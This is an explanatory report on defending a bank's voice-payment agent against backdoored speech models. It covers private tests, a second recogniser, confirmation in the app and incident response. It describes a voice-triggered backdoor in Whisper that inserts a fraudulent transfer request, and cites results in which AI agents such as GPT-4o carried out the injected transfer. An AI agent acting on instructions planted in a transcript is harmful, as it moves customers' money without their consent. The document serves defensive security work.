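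Other rented models are retired much sooner. In 2025 a customer named Daniel asked for help on a Microsoft forum with gpt-4o-transcribe, an OpenAI speech recogniser that he called the backbone of his service. He had deployed it in April, and it was due to retire in October. His settings allowed an automatic upgrade once a new default version appeared, but he could not find a newer version to switch to manually. The model was still a preview, and its short life is a good reason not to build a payment system on preview models.

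The bank has more control over the synthesiser because it downloads the files. The team should choose an exact revision, record the hash of every file and make the agent load a copy from the bank's own storage. An attacker who later took over the publisher's account, as researchers did with Kokoro's, could then affect the bank only if the bank downloaded the model again.

Customers should choose a model format such as safetensors, which stores no code, and leave the "trust_remote_code" setting off. They should also regularly update the library that loads the model, since one such library, NVIDIA's NeMo, had several flaws that let a model file run code. It's sensible to open a new model first on a machine that stores no passwords and has no network connection.

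### Testing with recordings that nobody else has

Public benchmarks are a poor test for tampering because attackers can train on them. Krčo and colleagues used LibriSpeech, a public collection of audiobooks, while planting their voice-activated backdoor in Whisper-medium. The backdoor increased the model's errors far less on LibriSpeech's test recordings than on FLEURS, which they had not used.

The bank should therefore set aside some calls that no contractor has handled and ask its own staff to transcribe them. Microsoft's testing tools require the customer to upload the test recordings, so a dishonest provider would know that a test was under way. The bank could instead send the recordings through the live endpoint, mixed in with ordinary calls.

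An average score can hide a problem that affects very few people. In one test on the largest Whisper model, Krčo and colleagues used 20 clips from each of 16 people with the same accent as the target. The backdoor activated on 22 of the 320 clips, or 7%. All 22 came from the same two people, so it activated on more than half of their clips. The bank needs a score for each speaker to notice such a problem.

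The bank should also test the people an attacker would most likely target, such as its directors and wealthiest customers, if they agree. On Whisper-medium, the backdoor worked on about half of the clips for the least vulnerable of the five actors. At that rate, five clips of the target would give the bank a 97% chance of seeing the backdoor work. Testing 1,000 people with five ten-second clips each takes only 14 hours of audio. If the backdoor worked on just 10% of the target's clips, the bank would need 29 clips per person for a 95% chance of seeing it.

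The team should score telephone calls, app calls and noisy calls separately. A backdoor can work on clear audio from an app and fail on a telephone line, as apparently happened in one of Krčo and colleagues' three training runs. A test that used only telephone audio would have missed that backdoor.

These tests can't cover every customer's voice or every possible sound, so the bank needs other protections once the agent is in use.

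### Checking payments with a second recogniser

*A Multiversion Programming Inspired Approach to Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples* (2018) proposes running several speech recognisers on the same audio and treating the audio as suspicious if their transcripts differ greatly. The method was designed for altered audio, but it should also help against backdoors, because a backdoor in one company's recogniser normally has no effect on another company's. The second transcript would therefore show what the caller said.

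Checking every call with a second recogniser could double the transcription bill, but the bank needs to check only the part where the caller asks for a payment. If payment requests make up 2% of the audio and the two recognisers cost the same, the bill rises by 2%. Both recognisers can run at the same time, so the caller waits only for the slower one.

The software should compare the payment details rather than the whole transcripts. If a caller says "pay Anna fifty pounds for the tickets" and the first recogniser adds a request to send $5,000 to a stranger, its transcript contains two payments while the second recogniser's contains one. Comparing details would also catch "don't pay Anna" turning into "do pay Anna", which barely changes the word error rate.

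Most disagreements will have innocent causes. *HALAS* (2026), a dataset of text that speech recognisers invented, used disagreement between models to find recordings that were hard to transcribe. If each recogniser gets the amount or the recipient wrong in 2% of payment requests, and their errors are independent, they would disagree on about 4%, or 40 of 1,000 payments a day. That's manageable if the agent only asks those callers to repeat themselves, but not if it freezes their accounts.

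#### When two recognisers share a weakness

Two products with different brand names can use the same encoder. *Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs* (2026) describes Whisper's encoder as widely used as a basis for audio language models, and *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder* (2025) warns that companies reuse open encoders in proprietary systems. If both suppliers had downloaded the same altered encoder, a siren could ruin both transcripts. The bank should ask each supplier which pretrained models it started from.

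Suppliers can also share training data. *Granary* (Koluguri, Sekoyan and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of 643,000 hours of speech in 25 languages, transcribed mostly with Whisper large-v3. NVIDIA lists Granary as the main training data for *parakeet-tdt-0.6b-v3*. A bank that checks Whisper against this version of Parakeet has two suppliers, but Parakeet was trained largely on Whisper's transcripts.

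Training one model on another's transcripts is more likely to pass on ordinary mistakes than a backdoor. A backdoor in Whisper would affect the transcripts only if its trigger occurred in the recordings, and Parakeet would learn the backdoor only if the trigger occurred often enough. Koluguri and colleagues also filtered out about 40% of the original audio, including clips with phrases that Whisper often invents, such as a French subtitle credit.

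Experiments with adversarial examples give some idea of how much the training data matters. Olivier, Abdullah and Raj (2022), in *Watch What You Pretrain For*, added faint noise to recordings so that two recognisers would output a sentence of the attacker's choice. They then gave the same recordings to other recognisers and measured how closely the output matched that sentence:

| Recognisers tested | Match with the attacker's sentence |
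|---|---|
| Six pretrained on untranscribed speech from the same source | 50–81% |
| Two pretrained on other untranscribed speech | 20–22% |
| Four without this kind of pretraining | 6–8% |

The design of the recogniser may matter too. *Hearing the Unspoken* (2026) tested a small Whisper model against four attacks developed on other recognisers, and its word error rate stayed within about 1.5 percentage points of the usual 4%. One suggested reason is that Whisper's decoder can use the surrounding words to correct a damaged one. The percentages don't carry over to backdoors, because these attacks exploit weaknesses that models share, while a backdoor has to be planted. The results still support choosing a second recogniser with a different design and different training data.

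The bank can measure independence on its private test calls. Suppose one recogniser gets the amount wrong in 50 of 1,000 calls and the other in 40. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in about two calls. If both are wrong in 20, bad phone lines may explain some of the overlap, but it would suggest a shared weakness if both gave the same wrong amount each time. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which is about models that write and test software, recommends repeating such measurements after every update. It says that different vendor names are weak evidence of independence. In text models, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same company shared more mistakes, as did larger models.

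Adapting both recognisers with the same 500 hours of calls could also give them a shared weakness, so the bank should leave the second one unadapted, even if that makes it slightly less accurate. The two services should have separate logins, so that a thief with one password can't change both.

### Limiting what a transcript can do

The language model can't distinguish the caller's words from a sentence that the recogniser added. In the simulated bank that Krčo and colleagues built, agents often made the false transfer, and the results depended on the recogniser as well as the agent. When the request appeared in the transcript, GPT-4o made the transfer in 95% of cases with Qwen2.5-Omni 3B as the recogniser and 57% with Whisper-medium.

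Telling the agent to watch for fraud is a weak protection. The payments team should treat the transcript as untrusted input and let the agent only propose a payment, by filling in the recipient and amount. An ordinary program can then check the proposal against fixed rules, such as a daily limit and a ban on paying new recipients by voice. That program should have no way to read instructions from the transcript.

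#### Confirming the payment somewhere else

The caller should then approve the payment in the bank's app, which shows the recipient and amount from the payment order itself. If the recogniser has turned £50 into £500, the caller can see the mistake. This check works against any trigger and any tampering with the speech models, including an undiscovered backdoor. It adds a few seconds to each payment and no delay to other calls.

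Confirming a payment by asking "Shall I pay Anna fifty pounds?" over the phone is a much weaker check. A tampered synthesiser could say "fifty" when the order is for £500, and a tampered recogniser could turn "no" into "yes". A one-time code sent by text message avoids the speech models, but the message should include the amount and recipient. Otherwise the code proves only that the caller has the phone. Callers can also give codes to fraudsters, and NIST's authentication guidelines do not count one-time codes as phishing-resistant.

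Some customers will approve a payment without reading the screen, so the bank still needs the limits on amounts and new recipients. Customers without a smartphone could confirm through a text message that includes the payment details or, for larger amounts, speak to staff.

### Why a voice match is not enough

The bank may also want to recognise callers by their voices. NIST's guidelines prohibit this: "Biometric comparison based on voice SHALL NOT be used." They allow other biometrics only together with a physical authenticator, such as a phone or a security key. The guidelines are for US government systems and don't bind banks. A bank could still use a voice match as one sign among several, but it shouldn't let a match alone give a caller access to an account.

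Two large cloud companies have withdrawn their voice login products. Microsoft scheduled Azure Speaker Recognition to retire on 30 September 2025. Microsoft's *What is speaker recognition?* gives no reason for the retirement and warns that the service wasn't meant to distinguish a live person from a recording or an imitation. Microsoft had already stopped accepting new customers, according to its *Limited Access to Speaker Recognition*.

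Amazon set 20 May 2026 as the last day of Amazon Connect Voice ID (AWS, *Use real-time caller authentication with Voice ID in Connect Customer*). Amazon stopped accepting new customers for the service a year before that date. AWS's *Amazon Connect Monthly Newsletter* (2025) says only that the decision came "after careful consideration", and suggests using one-time codes or a product from the security company Pindrop instead.

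Outsiders have offered reasons for the withdrawals that the companies did not. *AWS & Google Have Left the Voice Biometrics Market, Microsoft Is Retreating* (Mitchell, 2025) describes voice login for call centres as a niche market. The consultant Matt Smallman told Mitchell that Amazon's and Google's products never fitted the market well, and that the risk to the companies' reputations grew as synthetic speech became harder to detect. In Biometric Update's *Amazon to end support for voice biometrics, recommends Pindrop*, another consultant, Simon Marchand, blamed Amazon's lack of investment and expertise. None of them mentioned backdoors, so the withdrawals aren't evidence that anyone found one.

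AWS told customers affected by its withdrawal that their callers would have to enrol again with Pindrop, but Biometric Update reported, in a correction to its article, that customers could transfer their existing data. A bank that relies on a rented voice login should know how it would replace the service within a year.

### After a suspicious payment

Suppose a bank customer calls on 3 June about a £4,000 payment on 28 April that she never requested. The payments team should first switch voice payments to human staff, which stops further losses while the bank investigates.

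The security team then needs the original audio, the transcript, the model's identifier and the record of the confirmation, but the audio may no longer exist. Customers of Microsoft's custom speech have to turn on audio logging themselves when they create an endpoint. Microsoft deletes the logs from its own storage after 30 days, which in this case was 28 May. It does not automatically delete them from storage that the customer has linked to the service, according to Microsoft's *Deploy a custom speech model*. The bank should link its own storage before launch and decide how long it may keep recordings of customers' voices.

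If the audio still exists, the team can replay an exact copy through the current model, an earlier version and the second recogniser. If only the current model adds the £4,000 request, and does so repeatedly, the bank has strong evidence of a fault in that model, but still wouldn't know whether an attack caused it. Converting the file or reducing its noise could destroy the trigger, so the team should keep the original file unchanged.

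Next, the bank returns to an earlier model. On Microsoft's service, the bank can change the model behind an existing endpoint without downtime, whereas a new endpoint can take up to 30 minutes to start. The earlier model must not have expired, and it should predate the suspect recordings, because a version trained on the same poisoned calls may have the same backdoor.

The speech team can then retrain from checked data. With the source records, it can remove one contractor's transcripts instead of discarding all 500 hours. It should start again from the base model, because further training doesn't reliably remove a backdoor. The original base model may no longer be available, since Microsoft allows training on a base model for only one year after the quarter in which it was created. If the team uses a newer one, it has to repeat all its tests.

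The bank should also tell the provider, the receiving bank and the affected customers. Its lawyers should know in advance which authorities to notify and how quickly. If the fault came from a downloaded model, the model hub and the publisher need the model's exact version and hash so that they can warn other users.

### What a contract can replace

A customer of a closed API can't inspect the training data, hash the weights or retrain the model, and may not be able to keep or restore an old version. The customer also can't tell whether the provider runs the same model for everyone.

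The bank can at least look for unannounced changes. It could send the same 200 recordings every night and compare the transcripts with those from the night before. If several change at once, the provider has probably updated the model or its settings, and the bank should repeat its full tests. A new backdoor that affected none of the 200 recordings would go unnoticed.

A contract can cover some of the rest. The bank's purchasing team could ask the provider to:

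- give notice before changing a model, and keep the old one available while the bank tests the new one
- name the pretrained models and data suppliers it relied on
- keep old versions long enough for an investigation
- report break-ins within a fixed number of hours
- keep the bank's calls out of its training data
- let an independent auditor examine its controls
- pay for losses that its own staff or systems cause

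These terms don't detect a backdoor, and a dishonest provider could break them in secret. They help more when an honest provider makes a mistake, because the bank finds out sooner and can recover some of its losses. A large bank may be able to negotiate them, but a small company usually has to accept the standard terms.

### Would running the model itself be safer?

If the bank trains and runs a recogniser on its own machines, the cloud provider's employees and other customers can no longer reach it. The model also stays the same until the bank changes it. The bank can check the files, keep every old version and retrain the whole model. It has 500 hours of transcribed calls for retraining, far more than the 80 hours that greatly weakened Yun and colleagues' siren backdoor.

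But the bank would probably still start from somebody else's pretrained model and train it on the same contractors' transcripts, and keeping the machines in its own building makes neither the model nor the transcripts safer.

The bank's own administrators also replace the provider's, so they have to install security updates, protect the machines and answer alarms at night. The $81 cost of Dang and Ngo's training run included none of this work. If the bank hosts the model on rented cloud machines, it controls the model, but the provider still controls the hardware, unless the machines offer attestation.

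Self-hosting makes sense for a bank that already has a capable speech and security team. A bank without one is probably safer renting an adaptation service with a fixed version, since its own neglected server could be easier to attack than a large cloud provider. Both kinds of bank should confirm payments outside the voice channel.

The table rates each measure against the main ways of attacking the bank. "Limits harm" includes measures that catch only some attacks. Self-hosting here means the bank trains and runs the model on its own machines.

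| Attack route | Source records and label checks | Fixed version and hash | Safe loading of files | Private tests | Second recogniser | Confirmation in the app | Self-hosting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor poisons the training data | Limits harm | Does nothing | Does nothing | Limits harm | Limits harm | Limits harm | Does nothing |
| Provider's employee tampers with training | Does nothing | Does nothing | Does nothing | Limits harm | Limits harm | Limits harm | Prevents |
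| Publisher releases a backdoored pretrained model | Does nothing | Does nothing | Does nothing | Limits harm | Limits harm | Limits harm | Does nothing |
| Attacker replaces a model the bank has already checked | Does nothing | Prevents | Limits harm | Limits harm | Limits harm | Limits harm | Does nothing |
| Downloaded model file contains hostile code | Does nothing | Does nothing | Prevents | Does nothing | Does nothing | Limits harm | Does nothing |
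| Provider updates a rented model without notice | Does nothing | Prevents, until the model expires | Does nothing | Limits harm, if repeated | Limits harm | Limits harm | Prevents |
| Thief uses the bank's own login | Limits harm | Limits harm | Does nothing | Limits harm | Limits harm, with a separate login | Limits harm | Does nothing |
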